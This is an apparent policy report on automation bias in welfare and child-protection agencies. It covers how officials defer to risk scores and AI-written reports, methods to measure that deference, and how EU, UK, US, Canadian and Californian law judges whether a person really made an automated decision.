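Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, tested a model's written output on officials who decide claims. Eight adjudicators at Colorado's labour department wrote follow-up questions for 200 past unemployment benefit claims, to establish why each claimant had left their job. In alternate weeks, a language model suggested topics and drafted questions for them to edit. The model was a version of Meta's Llama 3 small enough to run on the agency's own secure system.

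All eight adjudicators called the tool useful, but the measurements didn't support this. The tool saved an average of four seconds per claim, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Quality reviewers who compared the questionnaires without knowing how they were produced had no clear preference for those written with the tool. The adjudicators asked slightly more questions with it, 4.3 on average instead of 3.8.

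The reviewers tended to prefer the model's unedited questions to the ones the agency had originally sent, but they also preferred the questions that the trial's adjudicators wrote without help to those originals. The adjudicators in the trial may have been better than average, or may have taken more care because they had no backlog and knew that someone was watching. An agency that compared a new tool only with its old records could easily credit the tool with an improvement that came from the trial itself.

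A drafted question is also safer than a written conclusion. If the model suggests asking about an incident with a manager and there was none, the claimant can say so. A report that states the incident as fact doesn't give the claimant that chance. The Colorado result therefore doesn't show that trained officials resist persuasive reports, but it does show that experienced staff's opinion of a tool is a poor measure of its value, and that they may gain much less from AI text than the caseworkers in Los Angeles did.

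None of the experiments on students and the public reproduced the difficulty of checking a report against a long file, because their participants could see all the relevant facts at once. Suppose that a report on a family with dozens of case notes makes ten factual claims, each linked to its source, and that each takes a minute to check. Checking them all would take ten of the 12 minutes that a Douglas County team spends on a referral, so officials would probably check only the claims that surprised them. Even a complete check would not reveal that the report had left out the grandmother's stay in hospital. In practice, a report with linked sources may therefore work like an explanation that nobody can check.

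Officials have some protection that the experimental participants lacked. Allegheny County's screeners, for example, could open the case file, which probably helped them catch many of the wrong scores. A score alone leaves out the family's circumstances, so an official has a reason to read the file. A fluent report may weaken that reason because it seems to describe those circumstances already. If so, officials would check reports less often than scores, even though a report contains more to check. None of these studies recorded how often people opened the file after seeing a score or a report.

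## Setting up human review and measuring deference

An agency can log how often its officials open the file after seeing a score or a report. It also controls whether officials commit to a judgement before seeing the output, who else sees it, how much effort it takes to disagree with it, whether anyone decides alone, and how long officials have to decide. Researchers have studied first judgements a good deal and teams a little, but have hardly studied written reasons or time limits.

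### Judging before looking

A screener in Leo's agency could read the nurse's report and enter "screen in" or "screen out" before opening the score. Douglas County's teams did something similar by discussing each case before they saw its score. Recording the first judgement lets the agency see which decisions changed afterwards and gives the screener a reason to think the case through.

Most laboratory research uses this order. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 papers that measure whether people accept good advice and reject bad advice. In 20 of them, participants answered first, saw the AI's advice and could then revise their answer. The measures that helped included "cognitive forcing" (design features that make people think before they accept advice). Explanations by example and displays of the AI's uncertainty made no difference. But 20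 of the 22 papers tested laypeople, so their results are a weak guide to what trained officials would do.

The drawback of a first judgement is that people stick to it. Cohen and colleagues analysed 206 cases from their earlier puzzle experiment with 27 students, in which the student's first answer differed from the model's. Each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale was associated with 42% lower odds of switching to the model's answer, even after allowing for whether the student and the model were right. A screener who is confident but wrong about Leo might therefore be hard to correct.

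Some agencies might send officials only the cases in which the model has low confidence. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested this with 122 such items, 46 of which the model had answered correctly. Showing participants the model's top two answers raised their accuracy on those 46 but brought no meaningful gain on the other 76, where they adopted a wrong AI answer more often than not. Officials' own judgement matters most in such cases, so an agency has good reason to ask for it before showing them any of the model's output.

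### Two separate judgements and a tie-break

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, propose a stricter separation, in which a screener would decide Leo's case without seeing the model's output. The decision would stand if it matched that output. Otherwise, a second screener, also working without the output, would break the tie.

Berger and colleagues compared this scheme with ordinary AI advice in ten datasets, with over 41,000 human decisions in total on subjects such as skin cancer, fake videos and rearrest. The tie-break was more accurate in all ten, although the difference was negligible in one. Across all the data, its accuracy was 4.45 percentage points higher. The table shows how often the final answer was right when the person and the AI initially disagreed.

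| When the person and the AI disagreed | One person with AI advice | A second person breaks the tie |
|---|---|---|
| The AI was right | 34% | 71% |
| The AI was wrong | 80% | 47% |

People with advice mostly kept their own answer, whether they or the AI was right. The tie-break was much better at using the AI's correct answers but much worse at stopping its wrong ones. It performed better overall because the AI was right 77% of the time.

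The accuracy of the scheme is easy to calculate if people and the model make unrelated mistakes. Write h for the chance that a person is right and a for the chance that the model is right:

accuracy = h × a + h × (1 − a) × h + (1 − h) × a × h

The three terms cover cases where the first person and the model are both right, cases where only the first person is right and the second agrees with them, and cases where only the model is right and the second person agrees with it. If each person is right 70% of the time and the model 75%, the terms add up to 80.5%. One person who responded to advice at the rates in the table would be right about 74% of the time, slightly less often than the model alone.

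Real mistakes are often related, because a case that misleads the model tends to mislead people too. That is why tie-breakers rejected the wrong answer less than half the time. In Leo's agency, the danger is that the screener and the model both wrongly close a referral, since no one else would look at it. A supervisor could reread a random sample of the referrals that both closed.

Berger and colleagues tested the scheme by pairing up existing answers from people who had worked without AI, not by running it in a working office. The scheme needs a second person in 20–49% of cases, and they did not test what an advised person could do with the same extra labour. On the rearrest data, which come closest to welfare work, the scheme gained 5.8 points and needed a tie-break in 38% of cases, but the participants were laypeople recruited online. The weakest third of them gained 11.5 points and the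 strongest third almost nothing. Among dermatologists in one of the skin-cancer datasets, the strongest third were the ones who gained, so it is hard to predict which screeners would benefit.

This procedure requires the model's output to include a decision. A score therefore needs a cut-off, and the procedure cannot be used with a narrative report that makes no recommendation.

### Who sees the output, and who is watching

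Grimon and Mills report that in the Colorado trial, someone read the whole allegation aloud before a team member, usually the supervisor, opened the score. The investigators who later visited the family had no access to the score, which kept the visit independent of the prediction. An investigator who knows that a child scored 19 may search harder and find more, which would seem to confirm the score. Because the Colorado investigators did not know the scores, the injuries they found are reasonable evidence that teams had chosen families better.

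A report is harder than a score to keep from later decision-makers. If a paragraph about Leo's family stays in his file, it will reach the investigator, next year's screener and perhaps a court. Scores can also be passed on, since the Colorado teams usually wrote them in their notes, although Grimon and Mills heard of no investigator who looked them up. An agency that wants its investigators to judge independently has to decide where the report is stored as well as who receives it first.

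People also behave differently when others can see how much they rely on a model. In an experiment in *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), workers followed AI recommendations less often when their evaluator could see their reliance on them. The drop was equivalent to overturning 14% of the recommendations accepted by workers whose reliance stayed private. Welfare officials may instead follow recommendations more often when observed, because doing so protects them from blame, as Albright argues about judges. A manager who sees only the overrides will probably discourage them. A manager who looks for staff who always agree, as Austria's employment service did, may lead staff to make a few overrides for show.

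### Reasons, approvals, teams and time

No study seems to have varied only whether an override needs a written reason or a supervisor's approval. Sweden's employment service required a committee's approval for only some overrides. Caseworkers overrode recommendations less often when they needed this approval, but those cases also differed in other ways.

Asking for reasons only when officials disagree makes agreeing quicker, whether or not the output is right. Asking every official to write one sentence about the case before opening the output would remove that difference and record their first judgement. It might not improve their overrides, though, and Green cites evidence that automation bias persists despite training and explicit instructions to verify the output. Overrides are often mistaken, so requiring approval for them may block bad ones as well as good ones. To find out which it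 mostly blocks, an agency could give a sample of refused overrides to a reviewer who decides each case afresh without seeing the output.

The evidence on teams is mildly favourable. *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) compared groups and individuals using AI to predict reoffending. The groups were fairer on one criterion, equal accuracy for different kinds of defendant. In Colorado, where most teams had four to six members, racial and other gaps narrowed more on some measures when larger teams used the score. However, team size was not randomly assigned, and Grimon and Mills could not tell whether larger teams also protected children better.

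Outputs that seem to confirm each other can still mislead a team. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied quiz teams that could consult two AIs. When both AIs gave the same wrong answer, more than 10% of teams that had been right abandoned their answer. When a team was wrong and one AI agreed with it, the team rejected the other AI's correct answer 64.5% of the time. Showing reviewers a score beside a report based on the same records encourages this mistake, because the second output looks like independent confirmation.

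There is very little evidence on how the time available for review affects deference. The Colorado trial did not vary how long teams had, and access to the score did not significantly change how long they talked. Grimon and Mills mention an evaluation at another agency that found slightly shorter discussions. Neither result shows whether an official with five minutes would treat a report differently from an official with fifteen. An agency could test this fairly cheaply by giving a random share of referrals a longer slot.

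### Why 90% agreement may mean very little

Suppose that officials agree with a model's output in 90% of cases, but would have made the matching decision in 85% of cases without seeing it. The output then raised agreement by only five percentage points, so the 90% figure does not show that the model makes nine decisions in ten. Agreement could have risen by at most 15 points, and it rose by a third of that. Berger and colleagues use this ratio of actual to possible change for datasets with no recorded first judgement.

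*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analyses a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which a judge was shown bail recommendations in randomly chosen cases. The judge went against the recommendation in slightly more than 30% of cases. Seeing the recommendation raised agreement by about 5.6 percentage points, plus or minus roughly four, so most of the agreement would have occurred anyway. The recommendations did not change the judge's error rate.

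If officials record a first judgement, the agency can set aside cases in which that judgement already matched the output. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that these cases cannot show whether the person relied on the AI. The agency can use the remaining cases to measure how often people correct a wrong first judgement when the advice is right, and how often they keep a right first judgement when the advice is wrong. The table above gives estimates of 34% and 80% for these rates, respectively. Many studies report only a "switch fraction", the share of decisions that people change after advice, which mixes corrections with new mistakes.

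Probabilities allow a finer measure. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes the "weight of advice", which shows how far someone moves towards the model's number:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (model's estimate − first estimate)

A screener who puts Leo's chance of removal at 5%, sees the model's 14% and settles on 11% has moved 6 of the 9 percentage points toward the model's estimate, which gives a weight of 0.67. A weight of 0 would mean the screener ignored the model, and 1 would mean they adopted its number.

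All these measures rely on asking officials for a first judgement, which may change the behaviour the agency wants to measure. Busy officials may also enter anything to get to the next screen. The agency can avoid both problems by withholding the output in some cases at random.

### Counting the errors that the output caused

Deference does most harm when the output is wrong. The natural measure is the share of wrong outputs that officials adopt, but some of them would have made the same mistake unaided. The remedy is to subtract those:

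deference to wrong outputs = share of wrong outputs adopted − share of the same cases in which officials without the output make the same error

Suppose a model produces 100 wrong outputs and officials who see them adopt 60. Other officials decide the same 100 cases without the output and make the same error as the model in 35. Deference to wrong outputs is 60% − 35%, or 25 percentage points. When there are more than two options, the 35 includes only errors that match the model's. If the model wrongly recommends a parenting course and an unaided official wrongly closes the case, that case is not included.

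*AI Knows Best?* (2025) shows why the subtraction is necessary. When the AI's label on a tutoring question was wrong, tutors who saw it answered wrongly 66% of the time, and participants recruited online did so 75.5% of the time. A control group with no AI suggestions made significantly fewer errors on these questions, but still made some, so only the excess is due to the AI. In the Los Angeles trial on benefit rules, caseworkers' accuracy fell by 19.5 points when a suggestion was wrong, which gives a rough measure of deference among people who work with claimants. This figure could understate deference, because some caseworkers may have replaced their own wrong answer with the suggested one, which would not change their accuracy.

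The 25 points are a net figure. Perhaps the output misled 30 officials, while five others saw that it was absurd and so avoided a mistake they would otherwise have made.

An agency should do the same subtraction for correct outputs, because a tool that misleads people in some cases may help them in many more. One office could have both 90% agreement and 25 points of deference. This table assumes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions, of which the model gets 900 right.

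| Decisions that match the output | 900 right outputs | 100 wrong outputs | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials who do not see the output | 815 | 35 | 850 |
| Officials who see it | 840 | 60 | 900 |
| Difference | 25 | 25 | 50 |

The output leads to 25 extra right decisions and 25 extra wrong ones, so officials are right 880 times out of 1,000 with or without it. The model is right 90% of the time and staff agree with it 90% of the time, but the agency's decisions are no more accurate than before. They are worse if the mistakes the output causes do more damage than the ones it prevents.

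### Testing a report that contains no answer

The formula needs an output that officials can adopt, such as a score with a cut-off or a recommendation. A narrative report may only describe Leo's family, which leaves officials nothing to adopt. For such reports, an agency can instead plant errors in test reports and see whether they change decisions. No published study seems to have done this with welfare reports, so the method below is a proposal.

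The agency starts with closed or invented cases, so that no false statement can set off a real investigation. For each file it prepares an accurate report, a version that omits one important fact, and a version that misstates a fact. Two experienced officials should first independently agree that the omitted or misstated fact could change the decision. Each participant gets the full file and one version, chosen at random. The software records which documents they open, how long they take and what they decide. The agency asks them only afterwards whether anything in the report was missing or wrong, because asking earlier would prompt them to look for errors.

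The results for Leo might look like this, with invented numbers and 100 officials for each version.

| What the report says about 2023 | Noticed the error | Screened Leo in |
|---|---|---|
| "Investigators visited twice, saw food in the kitchen and found no neglect" (accurate) | – | 50 |
| "Investigators visited twice" (omission) | 10 | 62 |
| "Investigators visited twice and saw no food in the kitchen" (false) | 40 | 70 |

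The agency needs both columns because detection rates alone don't show which error changes more decisions. Officials noticed the false statement four times as often as the omission, yet it changed more decisions (20 in 100, compared with 12). Decision counts alone would not show that nine in ten officials missed the omission, which might matter far more in another case. A further group that gets the file but no report would show how even the accurate report affects decisions.

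Some planted errors should make a family look worse and others should make it look better, or officials will learn to correct in only one direction. It is also worth placing a few beside an accurate quotation from the file, because teams in *AI, Take the Wheel* were more willing to trust explanations that contained quotations, even though coherent reasoning was a better sign that the AI was right.

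Choosing what share of reports should contain errors is difficult. If half do, participants will check much more carefully than they do at work, but if only one in 50 does, the test takes a very long time. Telling staff that some cases are tests is fair to them and may make them somewhat more alert, but telling them which cases are tests would defeat the purpose.

The same method works for scores. Someone could delete the foster care stay of Leo's sister from the test data and run both tools. The score would fall and the report would lack the sentence about her stay, so officials would face the same fault in two forms. Allegheny County's display fault was an accidental test of this kind, but only for scores.

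### A trial of score against report

Green argues that before an agency adopts a tool, it should have to show that its form of human oversight works. For an agency choosing between a score and a report, the best evidence would be a trial that gives reviewers a score in some cases and a report in others.

The score and the report should draw on the same records, or the trial will compare two sets of facts. The agency must also record before the trial which action each output supports. The simplest way is to add the same recommendation to both. The trial then tests whether people follow "screen in" more often when it comes with a score or when it comes with a report. If the agency would never print a recommendation, officials outside the trial can read each output on its own and say which action it supports.

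A third group of cases with neither output lets researchers measure how much officials defer to each form, by subtracting the errors officials make unaided. Comparing the two forms does not strictly require this group, because random assignment makes unaided errors the same on average in the report and score groups. The difference in adoption therefore equals the difference in deference.

Suppose that officials adopt 40% of wrong outputs with a score and 50% with a report. The number of wrong outputs that each group needs is

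n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% in a two-sided test, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. The sum is 7.84 × (0.24 + 0.25) / 0.01, or about 385 wrong outputs per group. If one output in ten is wrong, each group needs about 3,850 cases, and the trial 7,700. A difference of 40% against 45% would take about four times as many.

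These are large numbers for child protection. The Colorado trial covered 2,832 referrals in 17 months, and at that rate, reaching 7,700 would take almost four years.

The total rises further if the agency assigns officials, not cases, to a form. One official's decisions resemble each other, so 20 decisions by one person carry less information than 20 by different people. The usual correction multiplies the sample by

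1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of wrong outputs that each official sees and ρ measures how alike one official's decisions are, from 0 to 1. With 20 wrong outputs each and a ρ of 0.05, the factor is 1.95. Each group then needs about 750 wrong outputs, which means 7,500 cases and 38 officials.

Assigning individual cases to reports or scores is easier than assigning officials, but an official who reads reports in the morning may start looking for the same facts in the afternoon's scored cases, which would make the effect of the format harder to measure. Families can also change groups if they come back, as could happen in a trial that assigned teams by day. Grimon and Mills avoided this by assigning households.

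An agency can avoid the long wait by testing officials on files with planted errors. If 80 officials each read 40 files, including ten with a planted error, the test produces 800 reviews of wrong outputs. At 12 minutes a file, each official spends eight hours reading. If only one file in ten had an error, each official would have to read 100 files over 20 hours to see ten errors. The test can show whether officials catch errors, but not what happens to families, so a sensible agency might use it to rule out a bad design before starting a live trial.

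Live cases raise the problem that the decision hides part of the evidence. If staff investigate Leo and he comes to no harm, no one knows whether he would have been safe anyway. Ben-Michael and colleagues show that random assignment still allows a fair comparison of errors. Take two groups of 1,000 referrals:

| Screened-out children | With a score | With a report |
|---|---|---|
| Later came to harm | 40 | 30 |
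| Came to no harm | 640 | 670 |

The report group missed ten fewer children. It also screened out 30 more of the children who were safe without an investigation. Random assignment gives both groups the same number of children who would be safe without one, on average, so the report group made 30 fewer needless investigations, although the total in each group is unknown.

This works only if the form of the output affects the child through the screening decision alone. If the report also reaches the investigator and improves the visit, the comparison will mix that effect with the effect of the screening decision, so the trial should withhold both outputs from investigators. The comparison also requires a measure of harm that staff do not control, such as hospital records.

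### Warning signs after launch

The override rate is a poor guide by itself because it doesn't show whether people are overriding the wrong advice or the right advice. In the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues, people chose which advice to override only slightly better than they would have at random. They overrode 39% of the wrong advice and 28% of the right advice, though their overall rate of 30.5% could look like healthy independence.

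Most other signs are ambiguous too. They are reasons to pull some files and look.

| Sign | Worrying explanation | Harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides fall although the model and the cases have not changed | Officials have stopped checking | Officials now know when the model is right |
| Officials decide within seconds of opening the output | They did not read the file | They read it beforehand |
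| First judgements match the output more and more often | Officials enter what they expect the model to produce | Officials have learned from the model |
| Written reasons repeat the report's phrases | Officials copy them without checking | The report described the case well |
| Overrides jump suddenly | The data contain a fault | The agency has a new policy or an unusual run of cases |
| Officials catch fewer planted errors than at launch | They check less | The new errors are harder |

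The agency should break these figures down by the direction of the output, since an overall rate can hide a lopsided pattern, as it did in Sweden. It should also break them down by caseload, because overrides that disappear in busy weeks suggest that officials override the model only when they have time.

The most informative check is to keep hiding the output in a small random share of cases. An agency with 1,000 referrals a month that hid it in 5% would collect 600 unaided decisions a year. That is enough to estimate, to within about three percentage points, how often officials' decisions match an output they haven't seen. If that rate rises from 85% towards 90%, the model may be changing how officials think even when they can't see its output. If the tool protects children, as it may have done in Colorado, hiding its output removes that protection in some cases, which is a reason to keep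 the share small.

Managers should judge staff on the quality of a sample of their decisions rather than on their override rates, because staff can raise those rates by overriding a few easy cases. If the tool is safe only because officials constantly override it, Green recommends improving the model or no longer using it.

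## Judging in law whether a person made the decision

Suppose a woman loses her income support after a review. She argues that software made the decision, and the official who signed the letter disagrees. The agency's logs of overrides and reading times could become evidence in court, but what must be proved depends on the country.

Legislators have taken two approaches. Under Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the British rules that grew out of it, whether the rules apply depends on how much a person contributed to the decision. Under the EU's AI Act and Canada's directive on automated decisions, it depends mainly on what the agency uses the tool for, so an official's signature doesn't exempt the tool. The US federal test falls in between because it depends on how much weight the output carried.

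### A refused loan in Germany

Article 22 restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have a legal or similarly significant effect on someone. Refusing a social benefit has a legal effect, as Rijo (2026) explains in *Explaining automated decision-making*. European regulators wrote in 2017 that human involvement takes a decision outside Article 22 only if it is meaningful, which excludes a "token review".

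The main ruling on Article 22 concerns a credit score. A lender in Germany turned down a woman known in court as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a credit agency. She asked SCHUFA to show her the data it held and to erase anything incorrect. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad description of its methods, but refused to disclose the facts and weights behind the score because they were trade secrets. It also said that its clients made the actual decisions, which is much the same defence a welfare agency makes when it calls its tool advisory.

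The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected this defence in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling. It held that the word "decision" is broad enough to include a calculated probability. Producing the score was automated profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate someone, for example by predicting their finances or behaviour. The score also had a significant effect, because the German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". Since the score played a "determining role", producing it was itself an automated decision.

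The CJEU also wanted to close a loophole. If the score counted only as a preparatory step, SCHUFA would not have to explain it to OQ, and the bank could not do so because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

An automated decision covered by Article 22 is lawful only if it is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or a law that protects the person's rights authorises it. A benefit claimant has no contract with the welfare office and can hardly refuse consent if that means losing the benefit, so in practice an agency needs such a law. The law must at least let people obtain human intervention, give their side and challenge the decision. The German court that referred the case also saw a problem in the German statute, which regulated the use of credit scores but not their production. A welfare statute that merely allows officials to consult a score could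 have the same gap.

### How strongly is "strongly"?

According to the CJEU, a score counts as a decision when the recipient "draws strongly" on it, but the court set no percentage. Mondaq's *With reference to the judgment of the Court of Justice* treats the meaning of "draws strongly" as an open question.

Figures from employment offices show how awkward it could be to test whether a decision draws strongly on software. Polish clerks hardly ever changed a profile, so they seem to have drawn strongly on the software. Swedish caseworkers rejected few recommendations that someone look for work alone, but about half of the recommendations for a programme. The CJEU considered only what happened after a low score, so a judge might likewise consider each type of Swedish recommendation separately. The judge could then find that the software makes the decision when it recommends looking for work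 alone, but not when it recommends a programme.

An agency that hides the model's output from staff in a random share of cases would have much better evidence to show a court than the rate at which staff agree with the model.

It is less clear how the ruling applies to an agency that calculates its own scores. The CJEU was concerned about a gap in legal protection when three parties are involved, and no such gap exists if the claimant can get an explanation from the agency that both scored and decided the claim. The agency's final decision could still count as solely automated if officials gave the score only a token review. The ruling probably matters most when a private firm or another public body supplies the score.

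Claimants are entitled to an explanation of an automated decision. Rijo reports that in February 2025 the CJEU required organisations to explain the procedure and principles they actually applied, and to take any claim of trade secrecy to a regulator or court. An agency can explain a regression fairly easily by listing its weights. A language model's report is harder to explain because, even if the agency discloses the instructions, the documents and the text, the reasons given in the text may not be what produced it.

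Regulators have an easier task when no person looked at the case. The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 in August 2026, as the EDPB reported in *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber's software could automatically suspend drivers over suspected fraud or low ratings, and drivers with persistently low ratings could lose their accounts permanently. "These decisions should first have been reviewed by a human," the authority's deputy chair said, according to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026). Uber said it would appeal. The case gives little guidance on benefits officers who routinely confirm many decisions a day.

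### Meaningful involvement in Britain

Britain kept the idea of a solely automated decision but changed its consequences. Since 5 February 2026, the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* has defined a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether there was meaningful involvement must consider how far the decision relies on profiling.

Most solely automated decisions are now lawful in Britain if the agency provides four safeguards. It must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), describes the change as one from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance*.

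A stricter rule covers sensitive data, such as health information, and under it a report may cause more legal difficulty than a score. Leo's file records that his mother went into hospital with depression. A score calculated from payment records would leave that out, but a summary of the file might include it. If the agency then used the summary to make a decision without meaningful human involvement, it would need either the mother's explicit consent or legal authority backed by a substantial public interest.

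The ICO's draft *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) sets out what meaningful involvement requires. The official should review the decision while it can still change, have the authority to change it, understand the system's limitations, and consider the relevant data behind the output. This applies to every case, so checking a sample is not enough. Designing the system or typing in the data is not enough either. The ICO also wants a record of how the official was involved.

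Officials can meet some of these criteria and fail others. Douglas County's teams usually formed a view before opening the score, so they would do well on influence, but many wrongly believed that the model used criminal records, so they would do worse on understanding. The ICO calls its list non-exhaustive and doesn't explain how to weigh the criteria against each other.

The draft also has a gap. In the ICO's view, software isn't making a decision of its own if it only applies a simple rule that a person has set, such as which payment cards a shop accepts. An income check like South Africa's, which rejects anyone with deposits above a fixed limit, might therefore fall outside the rules even though no official sees the case first. The better reading seems to be that treating every deposit as income already evaluates the person, but the draft doesn't settle this.

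These criteria are not final. The ICO began consulting on them in March 2026, and its *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published in November, still described the guidance as forthcoming. Ministers can also make regulations, subject to Parliament's approval, on which cases count as meaningful human involvement.

The 2025 Act has a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. An override button that nobody ever presses would therefore be enough to stop a decision from counting as entirely automated, which should not be the case in a benefits office.

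British officials also face older rules outside data protection law. Solicitors Journal's *AI and public law* warns that a court might find unlawful delegation if a computer seems to have taken a decision that the law gives to someone else. A body with discretion must also not "fetter" it by binding itself in advance. The law firm Pinsent Masons gives the example of reducing a range of possible outcomes to a yes-or-no procedure. A screen that offers only "pay" and "stop" could raise this problem if the law also lets the official reduce the payment or ask for more proof.

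### The AI Act and the preparatory summary

The AI Act classifies a tool by its intended purpose, before anyone has used it on a claimant. Its list of high-risk uses, Annex III, includes assessing eligibility for essential public benefits and services, and granting, reducing, withdrawing or reclaiming them. Software for reviewing the mother's income support clearly fits. A tool for screening reports of child maltreatment fits less well, because the reported family has not applied for a benefit or service.

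High-risk status brings duties on risk management, data governance, transparency, human oversight and registration, as Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) explains. Under the oversight duty in Article 14, developers must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output. Agencies must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. These oversight duties enable officials to disagree with the output, but developers and agencies can meet them even if no official ever does.

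Some tools on the list can be exempt from high-risk status. ITPro's *European Commission opens public consultation on long-awaited draft for high-risk AI guidelines* gives the four grounds for exemption: the tool performs a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has already completed, detects patterns in past decisions without influencing the human assessment, or does a preparatory task. A listed tool that profiles people is never exempt.

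A risk score profiles someone by definition, so the agency can't exempt the tool by calling it preparatory. A summary is harder to classify. One that only lists bank payments in date order doesn't obviously evaluate the claimant. But if it also includes the sentence "her spending does not fit the income she reported", it evaluates her economic situation. The tool has then probably profiled her, and that one sentence could change how the law treats the whole system.

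The European Commission interprets the exemption narrowly in draft guidelines published on 19 May 2026, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. Another firm, Freshfields, cites sorting documents into predefined categories as an example of a narrow procedural task. It adds that a component of a larger system can be exempt only if it is genuinely separable and does not contribute to the high-risk purpose. An agency couldn't rely on the exemption by splitting one tool into a "preparatory" summariser and a separate recommender, because their joint output would still influence the decision. Cuatrecasas also draws this point from the draft. The guidelines will not bind courts, but Jones Day expects them to become a benchmark for regulators. The Commission took comments until 23 July and plans to adopt the final version by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk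 Classification 2026*.

None of the high-risk duties applies to welfare tools yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July and postponed them (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). They will now apply to tools on the Annex III list from 2 December 2027 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). Until then, a claimant in the EU who wants to argue that software made the decision has to rely mainly on Article 22.

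### Principal basis, assistance and California's missing systems

The US federal test is in memorandum M-25-21, which the White House Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. It treats AI as "high-impact" if its output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision with a legal or significant effect on someone. The word "a" allows for more than one principal basis, so a tool can still meet the test when an official also reads the file. The memorandum presumes that tools for adjudicating important federal benefits are high-impact, though an agency's officials can determine otherwise. It binds only federal agencies, so it could cover a tool for deciding Social Security claims but not Allegheny County's screening tool.

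Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, first issued in 2019, covers technology that assists an official's judgement as well as technology that replaces it, so a federal department can't avoid the directive by adding a person to the process. The department must assess the system's likely impact on a four-level scale. At the top two levels a person must make the final decision, and the directive's other duties still apply. Like the US memorandum, the directive doesn't cover child protection, which in Canada is mainly a provincial responsibility.

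A 2023 California law uses a similarly broad definition to determine which "high-risk" automated decision systems state agencies report on each year. The definition covers software that produces a "simplified output", such as a score, classification or recommendation, and that assists or replaces human discretion in decisions with legal or similarly significant effects.

*California admits using high-risk AI* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the agencies disclosed no such systems one year and six the next. Some of the six were already in use when the state reported none, so new technology doesn't explain the whole increase. Agencies had to classify their own tools, and they could have misread the definition in several ways. An agency might think that a score doesn't materially affect anyone if an official has the final say, although the law expressly includes tools that only assist. It might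 also treat a fraud flag as administration rather than part of a benefit decision. The two totals don't show which mistakes the agencies made, and some agencies may not have looked for such systems at all.

Written reports could make this problem worse. A page of prose is not obviously a "simplified output", so an agency that replaced its risk score with a written summary might stop reporting the system, even if the summary influenced officials just as much. A public register that uses this definition is a poor guide to how many tools affect decisions about people.

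### One benefit claim and four outputs

The following four outputs are invented and draw on the same records about Leo's mother. The claim for income support is a better test than the referral about Leo, because stopping a benefit clearly has a legal effect, whereas people could dispute whether opening an investigation does.

| Form | What the official sees |
|---|---|
| Bare score | "Chance that this claim is invalid: 70%" |
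| Score with a default | The same score, with "Stop payment" already ticked. Payment stops after seven days unless the official unticks the box |
| Summary without a recommendation | "The claimant reported only her wages. Her bank statements show three payments from her brother since September. There is no loan agreement in the file." |
| Summary with a recommendation | The same text, followed by "Payment should stop." |

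The next table gives the likely answer under each test. The first two rows cover whether the decision to stop her payment was solely automated, and the others cover whether the tool falls under the rules for high-risk, high-impact or automated systems.

| Test | Bare score | Score with a default | Summary, no recommendation | Summary with a recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 22 | Depends on use | Yes if the official did nothing; otherwise depends on use | Probably not | Depends on use |
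| UK, meaningful involvement | Depends on use | Yes if the official did nothing; otherwise depends on use | Probably not if the official weighed the evidence | Depends on use |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Yes | Yes | Perhaps not, if it does not evaluate her | Yes |
| US, principal basis | Presumed, but depends on weight | Presumed, but depends on weight | Presumed, but easier to dispute | Presumed, but depends on weight |
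| Canada, assists or replaces | Yes | Yes | Probably | Yes |
| California, reporting | Yes | Yes | Arguably not | Yes |

In the first two rows, the bare score and the summary with a recommendation, whether a person made the decision depends on what the official does. An official who stops payment at 70% without opening the file, or after reading only the words "Payment should stop", has left the decision to the software. If the official phones the mother and learns that her brother was repaying a debt, a person has clearly made the decision, whichever output was on the screen.

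The default is different because it can take effect without any human act. If the official is on holiday for seven days, the payment stops and the decision is solely automated under both tests. If the official studied the case for an hour, agreed and left the box ticked, the decision is probably a human one, but the log might look the same. The agency would then have trouble proving that anyone was involved. This matters because the CJEU noted in SCHUFA that an organisation must be able to demonstrate its compliance. Requiring a click and a sentence of reasons for both "stop" and "continue" would avoid this problem, though neither the click nor the reasons would prove that the official thought about the case.

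Form matters most under the AI Act and California's law, where removing one sentence from the last summary could change the legal answer. The removal might make little practical difference, because "There is no loan agreement in the file" already suggests that the payments were income, and an official under pressure may read it as a reason to stop the benefit. The Commission's narrow reading of the exemption partly guards against this, since the tool still contributes to an assessment of her eligibility.

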